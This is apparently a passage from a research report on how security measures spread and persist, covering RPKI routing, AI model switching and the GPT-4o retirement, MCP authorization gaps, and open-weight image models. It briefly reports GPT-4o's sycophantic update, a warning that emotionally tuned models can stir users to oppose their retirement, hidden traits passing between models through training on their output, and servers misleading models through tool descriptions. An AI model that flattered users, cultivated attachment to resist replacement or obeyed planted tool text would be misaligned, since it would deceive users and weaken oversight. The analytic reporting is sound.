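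Actual protection is probably better than that, because large networks matter more than small ones. When a major backbone provider drops a false route, it also protects networks that would have learned the route from it. Madory and Snijders (2024), in *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone*, had estimated two years earlier that an invalid result cut a route's spread by between half and two-thirds. In April 2024 the American operator Zayo started to reject invalid routes from its customers, leaving only one of the largest backbone providers that did not. Popular destinations are also more likely to sign. In May 2024, about 70% of the traffic in Madory and Snijders's data went to valid routes, although only just over half of routes were valid.

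### Slow years, then steady growth

According to *RPKI* (Schulmann, Vogel and Waidner, 2024), only about a dozen internet providers had tried RPKI by 2013, mostly in tests. Much of the software was still a research prototype. Few networks signed their routes or checked the routes they received, and each practice gave little protection until the other was common.

Large companies helped to break this deadlock. Cloudflare, which delivers web content for many other companies, announced full support for checking in 2018, and Google and Amazon had begun to introduce it by 2021. The share of signed routes rose from about a third in early 2022 to half on 1 May 2024. But it has grown fairly steadily, rather than accelerating as it might under a strong network effect. It gained about six percentage points in the year to February 2026.

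Operators usually sign before they check, because signing carries little risk. Checking can cut an operator's customers off from a legitimate site whose owner has made a mistake in the record, and the customers may well blame the operator. Hermoso found that the most common error in invalid IPv4 routes had become a record that named a different network from the one announcing the addresses. Smaller networks also struggle to find staff time, and universities and government bodies often know little about RPKI. In North America, the registry ARIN asks users of its records to accept a long agreement that shields it from lawsuits, and some providers refuse.

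Checking routes also creates a new way to cause an outage. In January 2024 a hacker used the password "ripeadmin" to log into the registry account of the Spanish operator Orange España and changed its records so that many of the operator's routes became invalid. The attack worked because so many networks around the world had adopted the protection and therefore rejected those routes. One route's reach fell below 20%.

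In September 2024 the White House called RPKI mature and recommended it for all networks. Schulmann and colleagues were more critical, pointing out that routers eventually go back to accepting unchecked routes if their checking software stops working. One checking program had also rejected Amazon's records because of an optional field that the standard did not clearly cover, which left over 6,000 of Amazon's address blocks unprotected on networks that used the program. The researchers nevertheless subtitled their paper on RPKI "Not Perfect But Good Enough".

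Even perfect use of these records would confirm only the network at the start of a route. An attacker can still name the rightful network there and falsely claim to be on the path to it. A newer record, ASPA, lets each network list the providers that may carry its traffic, so others can reject many implausible paths. The number of networks with ASPA records rose during 2025 from 87 to 556, about 0.5% of all networks, as Snijders reported in a guest post on the blog of APNIC (2026), the Asia-Pacific registry. The specification was still unfinished in January 2026.

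### Why the web moved faster

HTTPS spread quickly only after 2015. It took more than 20 years to reach half of page loads, while RPKI reached half of routes in 12. The two measures differ, since page loads give popular sites more weight and each route counts once however busy it is. Even so, age alone does not explain why the web is now so far ahead of routing.

A more important difference is that a site adopting HTTPS early could protect its visitors the day it installed a certificate, whatever other sites did, because browsers already supported HTTPS. With RPKI, the owner of a signed route had to wait for other networks to start checking routes. RPKI resembles the automatic coupler in this respect, and HTTPS would be comparable only if half the cars had already had the coupler.

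Sponsors then removed most of the cost of HTTPS, and browser makers gave site owners a reason to address a risk that fell mainly on visitors. A site without HTTPS could lose search traffic, features and its visitors' confidence. Signing a route is also cheap for many networks, and Indonesia's share of signed routes rose from just over 60% to about 91% within a year. But a network that doesn't sign usually faces no penalty, because other networks still accept its routes.

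Backbone providers play a role in routing similar to that of browser makers on the web. They have rejected invalid routes, but they can't reject unsigned ones without cutting off more than a third of the internet's routes. This may become practical if the unsigned share falls to a few percent, as HTTP's did before Chrome introduced its prompt. It would still be a harsher step than Google's, because a browser can warn users and let them continue, while a router can only carry the traffic or drop it.

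## How firmly AI models hold their users

Lock-in depends on users staying. A Southern railroad that abandoned the 5-foot gauge on its own would have cut itself off from its neighbours, but a person who dislikes one AI assistant can try another within minutes. On the marketplace that researchers have studied most, none of the ten leading models in December 2025 had existed that February. Yet most firms in Microsoft's data did nearly all their work with one model, and switching can mean rewriting prompts, tests and software. Users seem loosely attached to particular models and more firmly to what they have built around them.

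### Turnover among the leading models

Most of the evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that lets software developers reach hundreds of models through a single connection. It publishes how many tokens each model processes. Tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write, and developers pay by the token.

*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) tracked the daily use of 249 models from January to April 2025, a period with three major releases. Developers adopted each new model quickly, and its use levelled off within a few weeks. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of its predecessor fell, but use of rival companies' models did not obviously change. Use of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash grew fast without a visible drop in the use of other models.

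Popular apps sent work to several models, though the figures do not show whether individual users did. Some preferences were hard to explain by price or test scores. Developers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though Claude cost more ($3 per million tokens, compared with $1.25) and scored lower on one coding test (60.4%, compared with 72.9%). Fradkin could not tell whether developers valued some quality that the test missed, trusted the brand or had tools that worked better with Claude.

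Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, extended the OpenRouter data to December 2025 and added records from Microsoft's Azure cloud service for July 2023 to June 2025. The ten most used models on OpenRouter in December handled about 60% of its tokens, up from about 30% in September and none in February, before any of them had been released. Among companies, Anthropic's share peaked at 50% early in the year, Google then overtook it, and xAI also led for a time.

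Adopters in Arthur's model choose once, but these developers could choose again at every release, so even a large lead did not last. Some of the turnover was between models from the same supplier, however, as when programmers moved from Claude 3.5 to 3.7 and then to versions 4 and 4.5.

In the Azure records, the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. But most firms with several models gave over 90% of their use to one, which Demirer and colleagues interpret as experimentation. OpenAI made nearly all the widely used models on Azure in this period, so even a firm using three models may have depended on one developer.

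*The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites surveys in which only 11% of teams changed provider in a year, while the share of enterprises using three or more model families rose from 68% to 81%. Companies seem to add suppliers more readily than they drop them. JPMorgan built an internal portal for over 200,000 employees so that it could move between outside models. The bank's data chief said the aim was "not to be beholden to any one model provider". A company that has connected a second supplier can leave the first more easily later, even if it rarely uses the second.

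### The users who stay

In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) used OpenRouter's records of more than 100 trillion tokens to measure how long people kept using a model. Most groups of new users stopped quickly. But about 40% of those who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still using it in the fifth month, a far higher share than among people who started later.

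Aubakirova and colleagues, who work for OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, compare this loyalty to the fit of Cinderella's slipper. They argue that people with a difficult problem stay with the first model that solves it because they build their systems around it. This is plausible, but they had no access to what users wrote, so they could not check which problems the models had solved. The earliest users may have stayed because they were the keenest. The measure also counts anyone who came back to the model in a given month as retained, even if they had moved most of their work elsewhere. Even in these unusually loyal groups, about 60% of users were no longer active after five months.

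Price differences may also be evidence of lock-in. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites a study of OpenRouter from May to September 2025, when closed models handled about 80% of tokens. Closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open models that reached about 90% of their performance. The paper concludes that customers were paying partly to avoid the cost of migration. They may also have thought the extra performance was worth the money.

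*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, a student thesis by Lisk (2026), estimates how demand responds to price changes. From August 2025 to February 2026, a price rise for one group of models shifted demand about 15 times more strongly toward others of the same kind (open or proprietary) than toward the other kind. Lisk had to assume the size of the total market, but the ratio hardly changed when that assumption was varied slightly. A cheap open model may therefore put little pressure on a proprietary one, even where switching is technically easy.

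The best figures on people who use chat assistants directly come from a late-2025 survey in *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026). Of 170 active users with complete answers, 82.4% had used two or more assistants in the past six months and 52.9% had used three or more. *Beyond Benchmarks* concludes that switching costs are negligible, but this goes further than the evidence, because someone who used ChatGPT every day and tried Gemini twice in six months would count as a user of both.

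Other answers in the same survey suggest some attachment. People whose first assistant was ChatGPT rated it 4.16 out of 5 on average, while those who came to it from another assistant rated it 2.82. Habit could explain the gap, but it could also be that dissatisfied people tend to try other assistants. When asked about a 25% price rise, 43.5% of 69 paying ChatGPT users said they would keep their plan and 20.3% said they would move to a competitor.

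### Who the samples leave out

OpenRouter's customers chose a service designed to make switching easy, so they probably switch more than most users. Many are young companies that build apps, and programming accounted for nearly half of recent use in Demirer and colleagues' data. OpenRouter's data exclude people who use ChatGPT's own app and companies that buy directly from a model's developer. Fradkin notes that the popular coding tool Cursor was also absent or did not disclose its use.

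Azure's customers are probably more established, but they could choose from only a limited set of models. Awan and colleagues recruited mainly through Reddit groups about technology, and about 80% of their respondents used an assistant daily. None of these studies reports separate results for hospitals, government offices or small businesses that bought one assistant in an office software package. Such users seem least likely to switch, so the published figures probably understate how firmly AI models hold the average user.

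### What a switch costs

Developers who build a product on a model write detailed instructions, called prompts, and adjust them until the answers are good enough. The same prompts may work less well on another model. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes moving a commercial question-answering system to a new model. The team needed a replacement that kept answers good and fast in every region without raising costs much. They could not compare candidates fairly using the old prompt, because a good model might do badly only because the prompt didn't suit it, so they had to adapt prompts as they tested models.

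Customers kept using older DeepSeek and Qwen models after newer ones appeared, according to *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), which examined requests made through the Chinese service AI Ping in the last quarter of 2025. Li and colleagues suggest that a version becomes a safe baseline once it has passed a company's own tests, though they did not follow individual customers to confirm this.

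The software around a model can also make it harder to switch. An AI agent needs descriptions of the tools it may use, such as a calendar or a database, and model developers have used different formats for these. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that moving between proprietary formats still takes adapter work, although a shared tool protocol has reduced it. Customers who keep an agent's memory or documents on a supplier's servers also have to export them when they switch. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) notes that fine-tuning a model, or training it further on a customer's own examples, can also tie a product to that model.

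Switching AI models takes some effort for individuals and more for organisations. One man interviewed for *One Is Not Enough* (2026) kept using Gemini for his hobbies because it already had information about his love of birds and he did not want to explain it to another model. An organisation may also need a new contract, a security review and staff training before it can change supplier. It would need these even if the new model were better and free.

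Customers cannot avoid such costs by staying with the same model, because suppliers retire old ones. According to *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, proprietary models have been retired roughly every 12 months, and every product built on them must then move to another model. Railway wagons, by contrast, could run for decades without their owners having to reconsider the coupler. Companies that rent a model have to repeat at least some of their testing with each move, which gives them a regular chance to change supplier or add a safeguard.

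### OpenAI-compatible interfaces

The connection to the model is one of the easier parts to replace. A program calls a model through an application programming interface (API), which sets the format of requests and responses. OpenAI's format became widely known early, and other suppliers chose to accept it. A developer can therefore often try another model by changing the web address, access key and model name, leaving most of the program unchanged.

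Li and colleagues tested 18 suppliers of open models. On average, 12.2 of them offered each tested model through an OpenAI-compatible interface, and 3.6 offered it through an Anthropic-compatible one. OpenAI's format is therefore a de facto standard, at least among these mainly Chinese services. Newcomers that accept the leader's format can use the software already written for it. This fits the simulation by Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar, in which removing the network effect for one group of adopters tended to revive competition.

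Compatibility was often incomplete. Some suppliers reported a failed request as a success and sent back an empty answer, or put an error message where the answer should be. Suppliers may also compress a model or add their own safety filters, so models with the same name can behave differently. A developer who moves to a cheaper host through a compatible interface could lose a safety filter without changing the model's name or seeing an error. Li and colleagues work for the company behind AI Ping, which routes customers between suppliers and so benefits if suppliers differ.

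Easy switching between models also makes the shared format harder to change. If OpenAI added a mandatory security field, thousands of programs and many competing suppliers would have to support it before anyone could safely reject requests without it. GSM's engineers faced the same problem when they tried to replace the A5/1 cipher, although software is much quicker to update than a base station.

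### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. In April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and OpenAI reversed it about a week later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* explained that the company had relied too heavily on short-term feedback, which led the model to give answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

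On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. Users began protesting within hours under the hashtag #keep4o. Within days OpenAI brought the model back for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026).

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts during the first nine days. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work, and some did both. One user who relied on it in a creative business called its sudden loss "a huge blow". Other users objected mainly to having no choice.

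Users no longer fully controlled when they got the restored model. In September 2025 OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT might move a sensitive or emotional conversation to another model, regardless of which model the user had picked. In January 2026 it gave two weeks' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Business and education customers could keep using it in their customised assistants until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

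OpenAI (2026) justified the decision by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. By then, most users had to pay for access and select it in place of the default, so the figure does not measure how many people preferred it. On a service of ChatGPT's size, 0.1% could also be hundreds of thousands of people. Still, the figure suggests that changing a default moves nearly everyone, including many who would not have asked for the change.

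Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 #keep4o posts by 6,270 accounts from August 2025 to March 2026. Posting peaked around GPT-4o's retirement in February 2026. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, about 37% cited trust or an emotional bond and 28% cited the lack of an equivalent replacement. The sample includes only people committed enough to use the hashtag, so these percentages don't measure what typical users thought.

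The protesters wanted more than flattery. OpenAI had withdrawn the update with the worst flattery months earlier, and many people praised GPT-4o's creativity or its usefulness at work. But many protesters also wanted to keep their emotional closeness to the model, while OpenAI had presented GPT-5 as reducing "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes their attachment a safety concern in itself.

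Users delayed the change by six months. OpenAI also said their feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let people adjust how warm and enthusiastic the assistant sounds. A trait can therefore pass from one model to the next because customers ask for it, even when there is no technical reason to keep it.

OpenAI could remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT because the model ran on computers it controlled. Users could not keep a copy, as they could with a downloadable model. ETSI had much less power over GEA-1, which stayed in phones for years after the ban. A company that hosts a model can add or remove a safeguard for all its users in one update.

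### Can coding agents make migration cheap?

Much of the cost of switching is programming work, which AI increasingly does. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci et al., 2025) describes 39 migrations that three developers carried out over twelve months. A language model generated about 74% of the code changes, and the developers estimated that the work took half as long as earlier manual migrations. There was no control group to check this estimate against, and Google could change all the code involved because it owned it. Coding agents have improved greatly since then, so the savings today are probably larger.

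Cheaper programming would reduce switching costs more than network effects. An agent might rewrite a company's software for a new protocol in a day, but the company would still have to wait for its partners to accept that protocol. Agents could also make the switch cheaper for each partner, which should make a common deadline easier to meet, but somebody would still have to set the deadline.

### The pace of AI and the meaning of "decades"

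How long any of this lasts depends partly on how fast AI improves. In *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, AI takes over most AI research during 2027.

If progress is nearly that fast, AI could soon rebuild most of the software that now ties customers to a model, and few technical choices would need to last for decades. A safety practice that lasted only two years could still matter a great deal, because developers would use it while building the systems that take over their research. If progress is much slower, today's interfaces and habits will have time to build up a large installed base, as the GSM cipher A5/1 did in the two decades before researchers broke it in practice.

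## The Model Context Protocol and its missing authorization rules

A company can switch to another AI model and keep the software that connects the model to its calendars, files and databases. Many of these connections use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic released in November 2024 with no rules about who may use a connection. MCP's developers added rules within five months and have tightened them three times since. But authorization remains optional, and scans in 2026 found many servers that ran old versions or accepted requests from anyone.

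### How a model calls a tool

An MCP server is a program that gives AI applications access to something, such as a calendar or a customer database. The client is the part of an application that connects to servers. Suppose someone asks an AI assistant for a flight to Lisbon on Friday:

1. The client requests a list of the server's tools. For each tool, the server returns a name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs that the tool needs.
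2. The model reads the descriptions, picks a flight search and fills in the city and date.
3. The client sends this call to the server, which runs the search and returns the results for the model to read.

The model acts on text that the server's operator wrote, so a dishonest operator can mislead it through a tool's description or result. A login doesn't prevent this, because it checks who is calling, not whether the operator is honest.

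An MCP server can run on the user's own computer or on the internet. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the missing rules to MCP's origins in local use. An application that starts a server on its own machine hardly needs to log in to it. A server on the internet receives requests from strangers, so it needs authentication, which establishes who is calling, and authorization, which decides what that caller may do. SS7, the telephone signalling system, also began without authentication.

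### How rivals came to share it

By December 2025, ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all worked with MCP servers, and MCP's software kits had 97 million downloads a month, according to the project that maintains the standard (Model Context Protocol, 2025). By July 2026, monthly downloads were close to half a billion (Model Context Protocol, 2026). There are fewer users than downloads because automated systems download the same kit repeatedly.

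Lists of servers are better evidence of adoption. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) counted 21,643 servers in MCP's official registry in August 2026. Two months later, *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found 49,562 records there, though the two counts may not be strictly comparable.

In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation, which looks after many open-source projects. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* names OpenAI and the payments company Block as co-founders, with support from Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. Companies that build on MCP now have less reason to fear that a competitor will change it for its own benefit.

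Companies adopted MCP without any law or formal standards body requiring it. The US National Security Agency (NSA) called it "the de facto standard" for communication among AI services in its May 2026 guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*. MCP also has clear network effects, because each new server makes it more useful to people who build AI applications, and each new application gives others a reason to build servers.

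The best-known related protocol, Agent2Agent, mostly complements MCP. Google introduced it in April 2025 so that AI agents from different companies could hand tasks to one another, whereas MCP connects an agent to tools and data. An assistant might use Agent2Agent to have an airline's agent change a booking, and MCP to check its user's calendar.

MCP and Agent2Agent may compete more in future. MCP already has an extension for long-running tasks, and its roadmap of 16 November 2026 includes agents that delegate work to other agents. Zhou and colleagues expect MCP's approach to authentication to influence Agent2Agent, so weak authentication practices could spread even if developers moved away from MCP.

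### Five versions in 21 months

Each version of MCP takes its name from its date. The first, dated 5 November 2024, did not require remote servers to authenticate callers.

In March 2025 Model Context Protocol (2025) added an authorization framework based on OAuth 2.1. OAuth lets people give one app access to their account with another without revealing their password. The user logs in and approves the request, and the app requesting access, called the client, receives a token, a string of characters that grants it access. MCP clients also had to protect each login with a one-time secret, so that a thief who intercepted the login code could not use it. The new version recommended that servers let unknown clients register themselves, so that developers would not have to register every application with every server by hand.

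In the June 2025 version of MCP, a dedicated authorization server, rather than the MCP server, checks users and issues tokens, as the OAuth specialist Parecki (2025) explained. This makes MCP more compatible with companies' existing login systems. The new version also requires clients to state which MCP server each token is for (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Other servers can then reject the token, so a malicious server gains little by obtaining it.

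In November 2025 the protocol's developers changed how clients identify themselves. A client that registers itself can claim to be any application. Under the new method, the client supplies a web address where its own developer publishes its details, and the authorization server can check them. Self-registration remained as a fallback for older software.

The version of 28 July 2026 made much larger changes. Until then, a client and a server began with a handshake, and the server might have to keep track of the session that followed. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the removal of both the handshake and the session. Each request now carries the details that the handshake used to supply, so any of an operator's machines can answer it. Developers had wanted this mainly to serve more users more reliably.

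The same version tightened authorization, so, as with 3G, better security arrived with a feature that people wanted for other reasons. If a login response names the authorization server that sent it, the client must check that name. A client may not reuse one authorization server's credentials with another. The developers also deprecated self-registration, so it still works but new software should avoid it.

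Under a new policy, Model Context Protocol (MCP) developers must wait at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it. They plan to publish new versions every March and September, so they could remove self-registration in September 2027 at the earliest. Delimarsky, an MCP maintainer, explains in the proposal that the policy covers individual features, not whole versions. Wang and colleagues found no date for retiring old versions.

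Four main software kits, for the programming languages TypeScript, Python, Go and C#, supported the July version the day it came out. By comparison, mobile companies took years to support the A5/3 cipher.

### Servers that need no credentials

Publishing a rule quickly doesn't mean that servers follow it. Zhou and colleagues (May 2026) used two search engines for internet-connected systems to find MCP servers, then contacted each one. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) combined eleven sources, including software registries, and tested live servers in July. In August, Kraishan scanned the source code of 14,353 servers from the official registry without contacting any.

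| Study | Servers checked | Share needing no credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 | 40.6% |
| Padilla (scan of 21 July) | 464 | 22.8% |
| Kraishan | 14,353 | 9.6% flagged, about 6.8% after correction for false alarms |

The differences come at least partly from what each study counted. Kraishan's sample includes many programs that people install on their own computers, where the problem often doesn't arise. Internet scans find forgotten experiments as well as working services. Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues examined were tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's internal service, mistakenly left without a login, that gave anyone access to more than 5,000 customer records.

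Padilla reports that 91.8% of 414 tested servers lacked OAuth, but this doesn't mean they were all insecure. Many used a fixed key instead, which is less flexible than OAuth but still keeps strangers out if the key is strong. Some servers don't need a login at all. A public weather service can safely answer anyone, although the NSA warns that developers may later reuse such a server for sensitive data.

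Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that did use OAuth and found at least one flaw in each. Of these, 115 had flaws in self-registration. In 81, the authorization server accepted logins without the one-time secret or with a weakened form of it, even though MCP had required clients to use the secret since March 2025. The 119 are not typical, because the researchers chose servers that allowed self-registration and could not test 316 others behind strict company controls. Still, the result resembles the case of GEA-1, the banned cipher that stayed in mobile phones while nobody tested for it. MCP's maintainers run conformance tests on their software kits, but a developer can still set up a server badly with a kit that passes.

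### How many servers run old versions

Wang and colleagues randomly selected 1,000 remote servers from the official registry. On 24 October and 24 November 2026, they sent each server two requests without credentials, one in the July 2026 format and one in the older format.

| Response | October | November |
|---|---|---|
| Old protocol only | 499 | 400 |
| Both | 98 | 123 |
| New protocol only | 29 | 26 |
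| Required credentials | 292 | 275 |
| Unreachable or unclear | 82 | 176 |

In October, 79.7% of the servers that revealed which protocol they used answered only the old one, and in November 72.9% did. Many servers share an operator, and Wang and colleagues estimated a plausible range of 59–82% for November after allowing for this. The figures exclude servers that required credentials, whose operators may be quicker to update.

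An old version can still be safe. Of the 523 servers that accepted the old format in November, 338 used the November 2025 version, which already has most of the authorization rules. Only 17 used the original 2024 version. Servers can also answer a greeting without credentials but require them before carrying out a call.

It is hard to tell from two measurements a month apart how long the old versions will last. Of 422 servers that used only the old protocol in October and were still visible in November, 27 had added the new one. If 6.4% added it every month, half would have it in less than a year. But 17 of the 27 had required credentials for the new protocol in October, so they may have supported it already. Without these and similar cases, the figure is 10 out of 386, and at that rate it would take more than two years for half to add it.

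New servers also keep adding to the number that run only the old protocol. At least 581 of the 1,000 servers first appeared in the registry more than about four weeks after the July version came out. Even if all the other servers ran only the old protocol, at least 80 of these newer servers must have done so too, and the true number is probably much higher. Their developers had no old equipment to replace, but they may have followed old instructions, reused old code, or wanted to reach clients that had not changed yet.

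Old servers might disappear. Padilla found that 41.6% of the servers in one scan were gone three days later. Registry servers seem to last longer. After a month, Wang and colleagues failed to reach only 68 of their 626 visible servers, and 46 of those failures came from a single host. Software can also keep supporting old interfaces without any old hardware. Wang and colleagues cite a study of 51 applications written in the Python programming language, 49 of which still worked with Python 2 about eight years after Python 3 came out.

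### What the NSA found missing

The NSA wrote its guidance for organisations that want to use MCP in sensitive work. It concluded that MCP had spread faster than its security model had developed. Its authors worked from the November 2025 version, in which authorization was still optional, and found several gaps:

- MCP does not define how to link a session to a particular person or program.
- Clients and servers have no standard way to agree on roles, such as permission to read records but not delete them.
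- The specification does not require tokens to expire or say how to revoke them.
- An operator can often change what a server does after a user has approved it, without asking the user again.

In Kraishan's census, 40.6% of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version had changed in ways that left their listed identifiers the same, such as a rewritten description. About 370 had moved to a different host under the same name. Most of these changes may be harmless maintenance, but MCP does not alert people who have already installed a server when it changes. The registry also keeps no record of a server's tools, so nobody can use it to check whether the tools have changed.

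Broad permissions can turn a small mistake into a serious leak. The NSA describes a connection to GitHub, a service that stores software code, that could give tools access to all of a user's private and public projects. A compromised tool could then copy private material into a public project.

The NSA therefore gives sensible but non-binding advice on using MCP better and adding controls around it. It recommends that organisations choose servers that are still maintained, keep sensitive data away from public tools, and run each tool with as few permissions as possible. They should also treat every tool's output as untrustworthy, log all calls, and search their networks for unauthorised servers.

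The July revision addressed some of the criticism. The NSA had worried about stolen sessions and about servers that send requests to clients. MCP no longer has sessions, and a server that needs something from the user now indicates this in its reply to the client's request. But the revision doesn't set a standard for roles or require tokens to expire.

### How much the protocol should decide

Leaving permissions to implementers is defensible, because a hospital, a bank and a weather service need different rules, and no protocol could list them all. The web's protocol doesn't specify who may read a page either. MCP also has an optional extension that lets a company manage its employees' access through its central login system, according to the MCP project's 2026 announcement. An organisation with competent security staff can therefore build a safe system on MCP today.

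A protocol can provide a common way to express permissions without deciding what they should be. If every server invents its own roles, the company that runs an agent can't easily tell all of them that the agent may read but not delete. Developers in a hurry may then grant full access because that works everywhere.

A common method becomes more necessary as agents do more without supervision. The November roadmap says that MCP's authorization "assumes a person with a browser" who can approve access, but an agent may run overnight while its user is asleep, or start other agents that should have fewer permissions than it has. According to the roadmap, existing servers rely on keys that users paste in and on long-lived tokens. The maintainers plan a standard way for agents to identify themselves, and tokens that work only for the client that received them. They were still forming the group for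 this work in November, and the next version is due on 30 March 2027.

### Who could make servers change

The developers of the most popular AI applications could press MCP server operators to improve security, as browser makers pressed websites to adopt HTTPS. If ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot all refused unsafe servers, operators would have a strong reason to fix them. But an application that dropped the old protocol in November 2026 would have lost access to nearly three-quarters of the servers whose version Wang and colleagues could see, and the researchers advise applications to keep supporting the old protocol. As with HTTPS, the harshest measures may have to wait until most servers have switched. Developers could start with a warning when a server handles private data without a login.

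A single host also seems able to update many servers at once. Of the 27 servers that added the new protocol between October and November, 16 shared one domain and appear to have changed together, although they may have supported the protocol earlier behind a login.

The registry is another possible control point, at least for servers whose operators want people to find them. It could record each server's tools, so that an application could compare them with the ones its user approved and ask for approval again if they changed. Kraishan recommends changes to the registry's design and suggests that clients keep using the version a user has approved until the user accepts a new one. This would catch unwelcome changes, but it would also delay security fixes until users approved them.

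## Open-weight models and models trained on other models' output

OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but a developer that publishes an open-weight model cannot recall the copies that people have downloaded. The publisher of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a 2022 image generator, deleted it, but more than a year later people and programs were still downloading a copy millions of times a month. An early model can also affect later ones because developers often train one model on the output of another. In experiments, such training has passed hidden traits readily between models built on the same base, and weakly or not at all between models built on different ones.

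### Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its filtered successor

Stable Diffusion turns a written description into a picture. Stability AI released the first version, which it developed with the company Runway and a university research group, on 22 August 2022. The model could run on a home computer with a good graphics card. The software that came with it blacked out pictures it classed as sexually explicit, but this check was separate from the model and users could switch it off.

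Stability AI achieved very little by holding back Stable Diffusion 1.5, because its partner Runway had the same file. Stability AI said it wanted to do more to prevent illegal uses, but Runway published the model in October 2022 on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Hugging Face then received a request to take the model down. In the thread *Legal issue(s)*, its staff flagged the upload as having disputed ownership and asked both companies to explain themselves in public. Stability AI soon dropped the matter.

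Version 2.0 followed about five weeks later. This time Stability AI had filtered most sexual images out of the training data, so users could not simply switch the safeguard off. Many users complained that the model drew people badly and was worse at imitating living artists and celebrities, though the weaker imitation came largely from a new component for interpreting descriptions. Within two weeks Stability AI released version 2.1 with a looser filter, conceding that the original filter had removed too much.

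Many users resisted at first just because they preferred the less filtered model. Version 1.5 was only weeks old, so lock-in can hardly have been the cause. But users then built add-ons for version 1.5, which gave other people a reason to choose it too. A method called DreamBooth let users teach the model a new face or object from a few photographs. LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning, stored such changes in a small file that others could download. ControlNet, released in February 2023, let users set a figure's pose or a picture's outline. An add-on made for version 1.5 generally did not work with 2.0, so anyone who moved to the filtered model had to give up a growing collection of add-ons.

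### What survived the deletion

Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion links to captioned pictures on the web. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory, a group that studied online abuse, reported that the list included more than 3,000 links to suspected child sexual abuse images, more than 1,000 of which outside checks confirmed. The nonprofit behind the list withdrew it and published a cleaned version in August 2024, but this could not change models already trained on the original. The Observatory advised websites to stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that had no added safeguards.

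IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) linked version 1.5 in particular to producing new abuse images, and criticised Hugging Face and another popular site, Civitai, for hosting it. Runway deleted its copy from Hugging Face in August 2024, eight months after the Stanford finding, though the timing alone does not show that the finding was the reason.

The deletion broke some people's software but did not make the model hard to find. In *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, aki0327 asked for help downloading the model to train it with DreamBooth, and another user pointed to an identical copy on Hugging Face. The site showed 3.77 million downloads of that copy in April 2025 and 2.36 million by November 2025. The number can fall because the site counts only recent downloads. Many of these downloads probably came from automated systems fetching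 the same file repeatedly, and the figures do not show what anyone used the model for.

Meanwhile, better models had replaced version 1.5 for much new work. Stability AI released SDXL in July 2023, nine months after version 1.5, and some of Stable Diffusion's original researchers released a strong competitor, Flux, in August 2024. In *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, a note accompanying an archived copy, ZXC172 calls the model several major upgrades behind. People made the new add-ons that SDXL required. Version 1.5 remained useful for old add-ons and for computers too weak to run its successors, but it dominated for a much shorter time than the link-and-pin coupler or the GSM cipher A5/1.

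Replacing an older model with a better one does much less to prevent misuse. Artists stop using version 1.5 when something better appears, but someone who wants to make illegal pictures may prefer it because it lacks later safeguards, and they need only one working copy. This isn't lock-in, because that copy would work just as well if everyone else stopped using the model. Large hosting sites can limit new downloads, and Hugging Face could have removed the replacement copy as well. Laws can also restrict businesses that build on such models, as the EU's ban on nudification apps does, but neither measure stops people from using copies already on their own computers.

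### Chinese models in American companies

Businesses now also depend on open-weight models, many of them Chinese. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees published a report on the trend after a seven-month investigation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), they found that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on the leading repository over the preceding year.

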